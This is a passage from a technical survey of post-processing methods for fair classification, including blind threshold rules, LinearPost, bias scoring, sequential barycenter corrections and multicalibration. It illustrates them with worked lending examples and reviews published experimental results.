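With c = 0.5 and corrections of −0.10 for women and −0.15 for the minority, minority women have a threshold of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. The lender still needs only 11 corrections. Equalized odds needs 22, because it has one set of multipliers for repayers and another for defaulters. The same derivation covers equal error rates and limits on ratios.

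### When the lender does not know the attributes

A lender without access to applicants' sex or ethnicity can estimate $g_{k,a}(x)$ from the other features by training a second model, the group predictor, on past cases that record the attributes. The attribute-by-attribute rule for demographic parity needs only 11 probabilities, one for each sex, race and age group. An intersectional rule would need probabilities for all 40 combinations, which are harder to estimate when some combinations are rare.

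Two applicants, Robin and Sam, both have a score of 0.55. Based on their applications, Robin has a 90% chance of being a man and an 80% chance of belonging to the majority. Sam's chances are 20% and 30%. For simplicity, this example uses the shifts in the table, although a lender would have to refit them for a blind rule.

$$t_{\text{Robin}}=0.5+(0.9-0.1)\times0.05+(0.8-0.2)\times0.10=0.60$$

$$t_{\text{Sam}}=0.5+(0.2-0.8)\times0.05+(0.3-0.7)\times0.10=0.43$$

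The lender refuses Robin and approves Sam, although it considers them equally likely to repay. It does not use their actual sex or ethnicity in the decision.

### Finding the multipliers

The formula specifies the form of the rule but not the values of the multipliers. Yang and colleagues find these by grid search, which tries many combinations and checks the accuracy and disparity of each. Each trial is quick because it reapplies the formula without retraining anything. With 20 candidate values each, the four multipliers for the intersections of two binary attributes give 160,000 combinations. The eight free shifts for sex, race and age would give about 26 billion.

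LinearPost, the method of Xian and Zhao, replaces the search with a linear program. It takes a sample of past applicants, with each one's estimated chance of repaying and estimated group probabilities, and solves for the probability of approving each applicant. The program minimises the expected cost of errors while keeping every group's estimated approval rate within half the tolerance of a central rate, which it also chooses, so no two groups' estimated rates can differ by more than the tolerance. For 40 intersections, this takes 40 comparisons with the central rate instead of 780 between pairs of intersections.

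The lender calculates each group's correction by dividing the program's dual value for that group by the group's share of applicants. The dual value measures how much the expected cost would fall if the group's limit were slightly looser. These corrections also work for new applicants, unlike the program's approval chances, which apply only to applicants in the sample.

The method accepts overlapping groups. The developer lists the sets to compare, such as the two sexes, the five races and the four age bands, and every applicant belongs to one group in each set. LinearPost also handles decisions with more than two outcomes, for example a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal. With r(x, y) for the expected cost of giving outcome y to an applicant with features x, and w(y, k) for the correction to that outcome for group k, the lender chooses the outcome with the smallest

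$$r(x,y)+\sum_k g_k(x)\,w(y,k)$$

In one experiment, Xian and Zhao classified 393,423 biographies into 28 occupations. Enforcing equalized odds between the sexes required 3,136 constraints. But all their experiments corrected for one attribute at a time, so they do not show how well the method works with overlapping groups.

The linear program's solution may require random decisions for applicants exactly at the threshold. LinearPost adds tiny random noise to the estimated costs so that ties almost never occur. The method can't enforce predictive parity. It also must be rerun whenever the lender wants to approve more or fewer people overall, because moving the base threshold can bring back the gaps between groups.

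### Bias scores

In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) reached an equivalent rule by asking which of a classifier's original decisions to reverse. The classifier initially approves everyone with a score above 0.5. Reversing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly if the classifier's confidence, measured by $|2\eta(x)-1|$, is low. This confidence is 0.10 for a score of 0.55 and 0.90 for a score of 0.95.

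A reversal also changes the gap between two groups a and b, by more if the applicant probably belongs to one of them. The bias score is the ratio of this benefit to the cost in accuracy:

$$b_k(x)=\pm\,\frac{1}{|2\eta(x)-1|}\left[\frac{P(A_k=a\mid x)}{P(A_k=a)}-\frac{P(A_k=b\mid x)}{P(A_k=b)}\right]$$

The sign is plus for an approval and minus for a refusal. The lender reverses the decision if the weighted sum of the applicant's bias scores, $\sum_k z_k b_k(x)$, is greater than 1.

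For Robin, the bracket comparing men with women is 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6, and the one comparing majority with minority is 1.2. Dividing by the confidence of 0.10 gives bias scores of 16 and 12. With weights of 0.05 for sex and 0.10 for ethnicity, the weighted sum is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so the lender turns Robin's approval into a refusal. Sam's bias scores are −12 and −8, and their weighted sum is −1.4, so Sam's approval stands. An applicant with Robin's group probabilities but a score of 0.95 would have a weighted sum of 0.22 and keep the loan. The shifted thresholds of 0.60 and 0.43 produce the same decisions, because the lender reverses a decision exactly when the score lies between 0.5 and the applicant's shifted threshold.

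The practical difference lies in how the developer fits the weights. Chen and colleagues use validation data, which are kept out of training and record everyone's label and protected attributes. They pick the weights with the highest accuracy among those that meet the tolerance on these data. To find one weight, they only need to try each validation case's bias score as the cut-off. For two weights, they try lines through pairs of cases, and 5,000 cases give about 12.5 million lines. Two weights are enough for demographic parity by sex and ethnicity if each has two values. Comparing every pair of values for sex, race and age would require 17 weights, far too many for this kind of search.

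Chen and colleagues tested their method on photographs of faces, among other data, again with one protected attribute at a time. In predicting whether people had labelled a face as attractive, the equalized-odds gap between the sexes was 23.8 points and accuracy was 81.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the gap on the test data fell to 2.2 points and accuracy to 80.1%. With a tolerance of 1 point, accuracy fell further, to 79.3%, but the gap rose to 4.0 points. One possible reason is that weights that meet a very tight tolerance on the validation data partly fit chance differences in that data.

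### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Yang and colleagues tested their rule on the Adult census and COMPAS datasets, both with one protected attribute and with sex and race together. They kept two race categories in each dataset, which made four intersections of sex and race. The two-attribute version of Adult had 15,507 people and COMPAS had 5,278. They used half of each dataset for testing and divided the other half between training the models and tuning the multipliers.

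The paper compares the rule with LinearPost and the reductions method, which imposes fairness during training by repeatedly reweighting the examples. The version that Yang and colleagues published in 2026 adds the bias-score method and a variant of LinearPost with calibrated probabilities. For a given disparity, their methods were usually more accurate than the alternatives, especially when the attributes were unknown. They had no competing method to compare for equal false positive rates on Adult. There, their methods reduced the disparity from 5.8 points to less than 1 point, while accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 86.1%.

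Knowing the attributes made a bigger difference on COMPAS than on Adult. Yang and colleagues suggest that COMPAS is too small to accurately estimate the probabilities of reoffending and group membership. They also built the same formula into training by giving each example its own penalties for errors. This version often did better than post-processing, mainly on COMPAS.

All the two-attribute tests required equality among the four intersections. They therefore support the general approach but don't measure how well the attribute-by-attribute rule performs on real data, where the lender has to estimate all the probabilities. The tests also involved only four groups, so they don't show whether grid search would still find good multipliers for 11.

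### What goes wrong when the group predictor is poor

Every blind rule described here depends on estimated group probabilities. Xian and Zhao construct a case in which small errors in these estimates do great damage. Suppose that half the applicants belong to the majority, and that the lender can predict repayment perfectly. If 52.5% of the majority and 47.5% of the minority repay, approving exactly those who repay gives a 5-point gap in approval rates. This just meets a tolerance of 5 points, so no adjustment is necessary.

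A repayer has a 52.5% chance of belonging to the majority, but the group predictor estimates 55%, and it errs by the same amount in the other direction for defaulters. On these estimates the gap is 10 points, so the linear program has to halve it, which it can do by refusing a random half of the repayers. This lowers accuracy from 100% to 75% to remove a disparity that came mostly from the group predictor's 2.5-point error.

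The opposite error hides a real disparity. If repayers have a 55% chance of belonging to the majority and the predictor puts it at 52.5%, the true gap is 10 points but the estimated gap is 5, so the lender changes nothing. Xian and Zhao prove an upper bound on how far the true gap can exceed the tolerance, which depends on the predictor's average error relative to the group's size. If the predicted probabilities are off by 1 point on average, the bound is 4 points when each group makes up half the applicants and 40 points when one group makes up 5%. The possible loss of accuracy also grows as the tolerance shrinks, so a lender with a weak group predictor should be wary of requiring near equality.

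Errors in the repayment score are less dangerous under demographic parity. If the score is off by 2 points on average and the group probabilities are right, the result is at most 4 points less accurate than the best fair rule and still meets the tolerance. Under equal opportunity or equalized odds, an inaccurate score can leave a gap even if the lender knows everyone's sex and ethnicity, because these criteria also group people by whether they would repay or default, which nobody knows at the time of the decision.

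The group predictor can be uncertain about people's groups, as long as its probabilities are right on average among applicants with the same score and the same predicted group probabilities. This is a form of multicalibration. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, calibrating the predictions often improved fairness, accuracy or both, though not consistently across datasets and criteria.

Fitting the weights on recorded attributes gives further protection. Chen and colleagues prove that with their method, errors in the group predictor reduce accuracy, while any unfairness beyond the tolerance depends only on the size of the validation data. They also used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, as the group predictor without training it on their photographs. With a tolerance of 5 points, the method still cut the gap between the sexes from 24.1 points to 1.0. Deliberately weakening their own predictor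 did no noticeable harm, but the weakened predictor was still right about 95% of the time. These tests are weak evidence for lending, because ethnicity is much harder to infer from a loan application than sex is to recognise in a photograph.

### The objection to using proxies

A blind adjustment does not use an applicant's ethnicity directly, but it depends on proxies, features that indicate ethnicity indirectly. Robin's threshold is higher than Sam's because Robin's application resembles those of majority men. If the applications differ in a neighbourhood or a first name, that feature can determine the outcome even though it adds no information about repayment. Anyone who thinks it wrong to judge applicants by ethnicity has reason to object to judging them by their probable ethnicity, whatever the law says about proxies.

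Blind adjustment can also help and harm the wrong people. If Robin is a minority woman, the attribute-aware rule in the table would set her threshold at 0.35, but the blind rule sets it at 0.60, and she loses a loan that the adjustment was meant to give her. If Sam is a majority man, the blind rule sets his threshold at 0.43 instead of 0.65. The harm falls on members of a disadvantaged group whose recorded features least resemble those of its other members.

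The best reply is that a blind rule has no other way to close the gap. If the features carried no information about ethnicity, every applicant's group probabilities would equal the population shares and the corrections would cancel out, but a blind classifier would also approve every ethnic group at the same rate. Any gap in its approval rates therefore comes from features that carry information about ethnicity, and removing the gap means offsetting their effect.

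Imposing fairness during training does not avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues prove that their training method and their post-processing method lead to the same optimal classifier when the probabilities are known. A model trained this way would also refuse Robin and approve Sam, even if the finished model never displayed a probability that Robin is a man. Post-processing makes the use of proxies explicit, which gives a rejected applicant clearer evidence for a complaint but also lets an auditor see how much each inferred attribute changed the decision. Neither approach resolves the complaint of a minority woman whom the lender mistakes for a majority man. To resolve it, the lender would have to know her attributes and be allowed to use them.

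## Correcting for one attribute after another

A lender could correct its scores for sex, then correct the result for race and then for age, instead of solving for all the corrections together. Each step compares only the groups of one attribute, so the groups stay large. In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) developed such a method for demographic parity and claimed that the order of the steps makes no difference. Their proof does not fit the procedure they describe, and when attributes are correlated, a later correction can partly undo an earlier one.

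### Giving every group the same distribution of scores

To correct for sex, the method finds an applicant's rank among people of the same sex, looks up the score at that rank in each group, and averages these scores. In this invented example, half the applicants are men and half are women:

| Rank within the group | Men's score | Women's score | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% from the bottom | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
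| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10% from the top | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A man who scored 0.60 and a woman who scored 0.50 both get 0.55. The average weights each group by its size, so if women made up only 30% of applicants, both would get 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57. In general, an applicant with features x in group a receives

$$f_B(x,a)=\sum_{a'}p_{a'}\,Q_{a'}\bigl(F_a(f(x,a))\bigr)$$

where f is the original score, $F_a$ turns a score into a rank within group a, $Q_{a'}$ turns that rank into a score in group a′, and $p_{a'}$ is the share of applicants in group a′.

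Men and women now have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold approves the same share of each. The lender can later move the threshold without refitting, whereas LinearPost would need refitting. The correction keeps the ranking within each sex, so the decisions are the same as if the lender had set a separate threshold for each sex at the same approval rate.

The new distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the two old ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how much it costs to turn one distribution into another, if moving a score costs the square of the distance moved. The cheapest way is to keep everyone in order and match the lowest score with the lowest, the median with the median, and so on. The squared distance between groups 1 and 2 is therefore

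$$W_2^2=\int_0^1\bigl(Q_1(u)-Q_2(u)\bigr)^2\,du$$

The barycenter is the distribution with the smallest total squared distance to the groups' score distributions, weighted by group size. At each rank, the weighted average of the groups' scores minimizes this distance, which gives the formula above. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) developed the method for a single attribute. If the original score is the best possible estimate, the corrected score has the smallest mean squared error of any score with the same distribution in every group.

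Fitting the correction requires past scores and protected attributes, but no record of who repaid. Using it requires each applicant's protected attributes, so the legal objections to separate thresholds also apply here. Hu and colleagues leave how to extend the method to equalized odds as an open question.

### Partial correction and results

The lender can set the strength of the correction separately for each attribute. For attribute k, it mixes the corrected and original scores:

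$$f^{\varepsilon_k}=(1-\varepsilon_k)\,f_{B_k}+\varepsilon_k\,f$$

Setting ε to 0 corrects the predictions fully, and setting it to 1 leaves them unchanged. With ε = 0.2 in the example, the median man gets 0.56 and the median woman 0.54, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.02. A lender might correct fully for race but only halfway for age.

Hu and colleagues measure unfairness by comparing each group's scores with the whole population's, rank by rank. They average the differences for each group, take the largest average for each attribute, and add these up across attributes. They tested their method on census records of 600,041 people in ten southern US states, with sex and race as the protected attributes. When predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the method reduced total unfairness from 0.354 to 0.009. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, fell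 from 0.753 to 0.730. A training method from Fairlearn reached the same F1-score but left an unfairness of 0.207, and it took about 355 seconds, compared with 11 for Hu and colleagues' method.

The results were much weaker on a dataset with ten attributes and only 4,464 records. The sequential correction left a total unfairness of 1.05, still less than the 1.59 left by Fairlearn's method and the 3.77 left by a third method, FairBalance. However, FairBalance had an F1-score of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the sequential correction.

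Stopping after correcting for only some attributes can hurt people whom the full correction would help. In the census data, correcting only for race lowered the average predicted income of women outside the racial minority. Hu and colleagues point out that these women might object to a plan that starts with race and leaves sex for later.

### Why the proof does not settle the order

The argument for ignoring the order of correction starts from the fact that the weighted average of four numbers stays the same if you first average them in pairs and then average the results. Barycenters of score distributions work the same way, because they average the groups' scores at each rank.

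To use this fact, the proof starts with all the intersections, such as majority men and minority women. It averages men and women within each ethnic group, then averages the ethnic groups. Starting with ethnicity within each sex gives the same result. But the procedure compares all men with all women, which pools the ethnic groups within each sex instead of averaging them. If half of the men are majority men who all score 0.8 and half are minority men who all score 0.4, pooling leaves those scores as they are, while averaging the two distributions rank by rank puts everyone at 0.6.

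The claim that the final score is the most accurate fair one has a related problem. The formula for several attributes equalises scores across all intersections of the attributes, but the unfairness measure only adds up the gaps for each attribute separately. If scores are balanced by sex and by ethnicity but not by their combination (fairness gerrymandering), the measure is already zero. The original score is then the most accurate fair one, but the formula would change it.

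### An example with averages

The effect of correlation between attributes is easier to see if each correction only equalises average scores, by adding or subtracting a constant for each group. Suppose the protected attributes are ethnicity and religion, and 80% of applicants belong either to both majorities or to both minorities. Suppose also that belonging to each majority adds one point, on an arbitrary scale, to an applicant's score on average.

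| | Both minorities | Ethnic majority only | Religious majority only | Both majorities | Ethnic gap | Religious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | | |
| Original average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After correcting for ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.64 |
| After then correcting for religion | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.48 | 0.88 | −0.38 | 0 |

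Correcting for religion reopens the ethnic gap in the opposite direction, with the ethnic majority now scoring 0.38 lower. Of the original 1.6-point ethnic gap, 1 point came from ethnicity and 0.6 from religion, because most of the ethnic majority also belongs to the religious majority. The ethnic correction removes both parts. The religious correction then takes more points from the religious majority, most of whom had already lost points for their religion.

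If the lender starts with religion instead, the ethnic gap ends at zero and the religious gap at −0.38. An applicant who belongs only to the ethnic majority gets an average of 0.52 in one order and 1.48 in the other. But the total gap is 0.38 either way, so a chart of total unfairness would show both orders ending at the same point. Hu and colleagues rely on such charts to say that their experiments confirm the theory.

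The interference is much smaller when attributes are nearly independent. In the example, the correlation between ethnicity and religion is 0.6. If it were 0.1, each gap would start at 1.1 and the ethnic gap would end at about −0.10. Sex and race are usually weakly correlated, which may be why the problem is barely noticeable in census data. Rank-based corrections can interfere slightly with each other even when the attributes are independent, because they stretch some parts of the score range more than others.

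The order of corrections has mattered to varying degrees in methods that change a model's internals or training. *HateDebias* (2024) corrected a hate-speech classifier for age, country, ethnicity and gender in all 24 possible orders, and the average remaining bias ranged from 0.027 to 0.064. One suggested reason is that training on later corrections undid earlier ones. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) removed information about protected attributes from representations of text in several languages. The steps were not mathematically interchangeable, but their order made little difference to performance.

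### Repeating the steps or correcting jointly

If the lender corrects for ethnicity again after religion and keeps alternating, the gaps in the example shrink. Each further round leaves 36% of the ethnic gap, which goes from −0.38 to −0.14, −0.05 and −0.02. The 36% is the square of the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.9 each round would leave 81%. Repeated recentring approaches the result of estimating both effects together and removing them while keeping the overall average at 1, which gives all four groups an average of 1. This reasoning does not automatically apply to rank-based corrections, so a lender that repeats those should measure every gap after each round.

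The lender can also apply the barycenter formula directly to the intersections, so the order of correction doesn't matter. But for sex, race and age, that requires 40 distributions instead of 11. If fairness on each attribute separately is enough, the lender can solve for all the constraints together, as LinearPost does.

A lender that makes only one pass should put the attribute with the strictest requirement last, because no later step disturbs that correction.

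### The EquiPy package

*EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python package for the sequential method. The paper repeats the claim about order, but its own example, which predicts the logarithm of income from census data, shows signs of interference.

| | Unfairness by ethnicity | Unfairness by sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.783 |
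| After correcting for ethnicity | 0.047 | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| After then correcting for sex | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.106 |

Correcting for sex raised the ethnic gap from 0.047 to 0.073. Fernandes Machado and colleagues reasonably regard this as almost no increase relative to the original 0.437. The rise is also smaller than the error left by the first step, so estimation error alone could explain it. The mean squared error of the predictions rose only slightly after the correction for ethnicity, from 0.544 to 0.552.

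They prefer correcting for each attribute in turn to merging the attributes into one, because the merged groups would be much smaller. Fernandes Machado, in *Ensuring Reliable and Transparent Algorithmic Fairness Through Optimal Transport and Uncertainty Quantification*, describes EquiPy as treating each attribute in turn, "as opposed to enforcing intersectional fairness". A lender that needs equality between intersectional groups therefore can't assume that EquiPy provides it.

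The package corrects for attributes in the column order the developer supplies. It keeps the scores from every step, so the developer can easily check whether the last correction reopened an earlier gap. It can also plot the results for every possible order. The reduction in unfairness attributed to each step depends on its position. In the census example, halving the ethnic gap removed 28% of total unfairness when it came first and 24% when it came second.

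EquiPy's reference pages could mislead a developer in two ways. They describe the input for fitting as labels, but the method needs the model's scores. They also describe leaving out ε as applying no correction, but in the published example the package corrects fully when ε is left out. Setting ε to 0 explicitly for each attribute avoids the ambiguity.

### When correcting one attribute harms another

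Chen and colleagues measured how a single correction for one attribute affects fairness for another that the developer ignores. They trained four kinds of model on five datasets, corrected for one of each dataset's two attributes at a time, and compared three fairness measures before and after. This gave 120 scenarios for each of the eleven methods, with each scenario averaged over 20 random splits of the data. Fairness for the ignored attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios, and the fall was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of all scenarios.

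Post-processing methods differed widely in how often they did harm. Reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions to favour the disadvantaged group and disfavour the advantaged one, was among the three worst methods, all of which did harm in more than 80% of scenarios. When it corrects for sex, women from the racial majority tend to gain and men from racial minorities tend to lose, which widens the gap between the races. The linear program of Hardt and colleagues apparently had the lowest rate of harm, at 22.5% of scenarios.

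Chen and colleagues also found less harm when the advantaged groups overlapped more. The averages example shows the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.6, correcting for ethnicity reduces the religious gap from 1.6 to 0.64. With a correlation of −0.6, both gaps would start at only 0.4, and correcting for ethnicity would increase the religious gap to 0.64. But the evidence from the real datasets is limited, because their correlations only ranged from −0.07 to 0.10. Two health datasets with almost identical correlations also had quite different rates of harm, about 69% and 50%.

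They did not test corrections in sequence because they expected that a later correction might not preserve an earlier one. When they applied the methods to both attributes at once, the linear program reduced the largest gap between intersections in 85% of scenarios, while reject option classification did so in only 6.7%. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, a newer comparison, the methods that reduced bias most on the chosen attribute also did the least harm to fairness on the other. These methods tune correlations in the data, and the better version reduced three measures of intersectional unfairness by 34% to 42%.

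Similar side effects appear in language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three small models to be less biased about gender. Most other biases also decreased on average, but bias about physical appearance increased in all three models when questions were ambiguous. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found both helpful and harmful side effects, with religion the most affected. It suggests correcting biases in order of how independent they are, but this would not help in the averages example, where a single pass leaves the same total gap in either order.

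## Correcting scores so that they are accurate in every subgroup

The methods described so far adjust scores or decisions until the groups' rates match. Another kind of post-processing tries to make the scores accurate in each group, without trying to match rates. If minority women with a score of 0.60 repay 75% of the time, the lender underrates them and should raise their scores to 0.75. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for many overlapping groups at once.

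### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy requires the average score in every group S on the list to match the group's share of positives, up to a tolerance α:

$$\bigl|E[f(X)-Y\mid X\in S]\bigr|\le\alpha$$

Here f(X) is the score and Y is the outcome. This standard is weak because in a group where everyone has a 50% chance of repaying, a model could give an arbitrary half of the members a score of 1 and the other half 0, and the average would still be right.

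Multicalibration rules this out by checking every score v separately:

$$\bigl|E[Y\mid f(X)=v,\;X\in S]-v\bigr|\le\alpha$$

The definition requires that about 60% of women with a score of 0.60 repay, and that every other score match the repayment rate just as closely, in every group. It exempts a small fraction of each group because some scores are too rare to check. The group predictor in LinearPost, by Xian and Zhao, must satisfy a form of this property.

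A lender can discriminate even when its scores are calibrated within a few large groups. For example, it could give every minority applicant the minority's average score. The scores would be calibrated for the minority as a whole, but creditworthy minority applicants would lose their loans. Multicalibration prevents this if its list of groups also includes some that separate stronger applicants from weaker ones, such as minority applicants with steady jobs. The list can therefore go far beyond protected attributes, for example to every group defined by a combination of four features.

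### How the algorithm works

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts from the base classifier's scores and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the scores into narrow ranges, such as 0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10 and so on.
2. For each group and range, compare the average score of the group's members in that range with the share of them who are positive. Skip combinations with too few people.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to all of those scores, capping the results at 0 and 1.
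4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new scores until no difference exceeds the tolerance, then give everyone in a range the same score, the range's average.

If one range covers all scores and the final averaging is skipped, the procedure produces multiaccuracy, which is simpler to illustrate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lender's list contains two overlapping groups, women and the minority, and that the tolerance is 2 points. Each of the four combinations of gender and minority status has the same number of applicants.

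| | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | All women | All minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 60% | 68% | 68% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Average score at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After adding 0.12 for women | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| After adding 0.06 for the minority | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
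| After subtracting 0.03 for women | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.705 |

The second correction makes women's scores 3 points too high, so the algorithm corrects them again. That leaves the minority's average 1.5 points too low, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

The intersections also end up within 2 points of their true rates, but only because the errors in this example add up across attributes. If majority men and minority women repaid at 70% and the other two intersections at 50%, an average score of 0.60 would match the repayment rate of each sex and each ethnic group. The algorithm would then change nothing unless the list included the intersections.

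### Why the process stops

Corrections for overlapping groups can disturb each other, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. It does, because every correction reduces the squared error. Suppose a correction covers n people with outcomes $y_i$ and scores $x_i$, and Δ is the average of $y_i-x_i$. Adding Δ to their scores reduces the total squared error by

$$\sum_i (y_i-x_i)^2-\sum_i (y_i-x_i-\Delta)^2=2\Delta\cdot n\Delta-n\Delta^2=n\Delta^2$$

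Capping a score at 0 or 1 brings it closer to the outcome. In the example, each correction covers half the applicants, so the first reduces the mean squared error by ½ × 0.12² = 0.0072. The second reduces it by 0.0018 and the third by 0.00045, even though the third makes the minority's average less accurate.

Each correction that is larger than α and covers at least a share β of the population lowers the mean squared error by at least α²β. This error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(α²β) such corrections. With a tolerance α of 5 points and a minimum share β of 1%, the limit is 40,000. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same argument with allowances for sampling error. They also prove that a multicalibrated score can be nearly as accurate as any given model, because a large change to that model's scores must improve them.

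*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that to score new applicants, the lender has to store the corrections and apply them in the order the algorithm made them. For a new applicant who is a minority woman, the lender adjusts the score by +0.12, then +0.06, then −0.03. The lender must know her sex and ethnicity to do this, so the legal objections to attribute-aware rules apply, although the lender can at least argue that the corrections make her score more accurate.

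### Early experiments

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) replaced the list of groups with an auditor, a simple model trained to predict the base classifier's errors from people's features. If the auditor finds a pattern in the errors, the method shifts the scores to correct it and audits them again. The auditor isn't given race or sex, but it can find groups through related features.

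Researchers trained a neural network on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs to classify people as men or women, then corrected it using a different set of photographs. Its error rate fell from 20.4% to 8.2% for Black women and from 23.1% to 11.3% for women overall, but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men. The method's "do no harm" guarantee allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a small additional amount, so it offers little protection to groups with moderate error rates.

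On a second set of photographs, more evenly balanced by sex and skin colour, the correction reduced the error for dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5% using only 855 images. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same images reduced the error to 6.8%, but only developers with access to the network can do this.

Much of the improvement on the Adult census data may have come from repairing a weak base model. The correction cut the overall error from 19.3% to 14.7%, but the gradient-boosted model that Morina and colleagues used on census data from the same source had an error of 14.65% before any fairness adjustment. Kim and colleagues suggest that poor initial training explains some of their results, but they doubt that it explains all of them.

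### Does a well-trained model need the correction?

Training a model to minimise its errors already pushes it towards accuracy in each group. If it underrates women who score 0.60, raising their scores would reduce its squared error, and a flexible model can learn to do so if its features identify them. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested how far ordinary training achieves this. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and compared models trained on all the available data with models trained on part of it and then corrected using the rest.

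The corrections included the original algorithm, a newer family of multicalibration algorithms, and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression ignores groups and fits a single rising curve from old scores to new ones. The table shows the calibration error in the group where it is largest on MEPS, an American survey of medical care. An error of 0.10 means scores are off by roughly 10 percentage points on average.

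| Base model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

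The first three models are already fairly well calibrated, and none of the corrections improves them by a statistically significant amount. The last three start with large errors and benefit from correction. The original algorithm reaches the same error and the same 83.5% accuracy with every base model, most likely because its best setting reserved all the data for the correction and left none to train a base model. Since about 17% of people in the survey are positive, predicting "no" for everyone would be almost as accurate.

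The other tabular datasets gave similar results, except for one on mortgage applications, where multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. On that dataset, the setting that gave a neural network the lowest group error reserved 40% of the training data for the correction and reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Multicalibration was more useful for images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classifies medical images. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six, and it did better than either kind of multicalibration (0.032 compared with 0.043) when a language model classified online comments for toxicity.

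Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, because it is fast and has no settings to tune, and then checking the worst group. The multicalibration algorithms needed long searches for good settings, and many settings made the scores worse. These conclusions apply to groups of at least 0.5% of the data, defined by one or two simple features, and a model could still be badly calibrated for groups that nobody checked.

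### Methods since 2025

Newer methods avoid some of these problems. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta has applied to hundreds of its models. The developer names the protected features but doesn't have to list any groups. The method trains a set of decision trees on people's features and current scores, so a tree can single out, for instance, women over 60 with scores between 0.3 and 0.4. It then feeds the corrected scores into another round, and stops when a round no longer improves predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, the base model stays unchanged.

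On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by an average of 56% across a large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. When Tax and colleagues checked only a short list of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm. But the base model was always logistic regression, so some of the improvement may come from adding a more flexible model, which a developer could have trained in the first place.

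Results from Meta's own systems partly answer this objection. MCGrad did better on 24 of 27 models that were already boosted decision trees and had been through ordinary calibration. However, these tests measured overall predictive performance, so they don't show whether the scores became more accurate for disadvantaged groups.

In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) consider whether the correction is worth the training data it uses. They prove that methods like MCGrad achieve multicalibration for every group if the trees are flexible enough to correct a group within a single range of scores. If the trees can correct only a whole group at once, these methods achieve only multiaccuracy. Earlier theory for MCGrad guaranteed accuracy only on average across groups. The scores must still be rounded once at the end, because otherwise the calibration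 error can be arbitrarily large. The new analysis doesn't reduce the amount of data required, so the practical doubt raised by Hansen and colleagues remains.

### Accurate scores can still give unequal decisions

Suppose a lender uses only two scores, 0.8 and 0.4, and both are exactly right in both ethnic groups. The lender approves applicants who score above 0.7.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
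| Applicants with a score of 0.8 | 600 | 300 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.4 | 400 | 700 |
| Applicants who repay | 640 | 520 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| TPR | 75% | 46% |
| FPR | 33% | 13% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the decisions violate demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. They satisfy predictive parity only because there is a single score above the threshold. If there were several, the groups could have different mixtures of them, and predictive parity could fail.

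Correcting the scores can even create a gap in approval rates. In the example with women and the minority, suppose that every applicant starts with a score of exactly 0.60 and the lender's threshold is 0.65. Before the correction, the lender approves nobody, which satisfies demographic parity. Afterwards, it approves everyone except the majority men.

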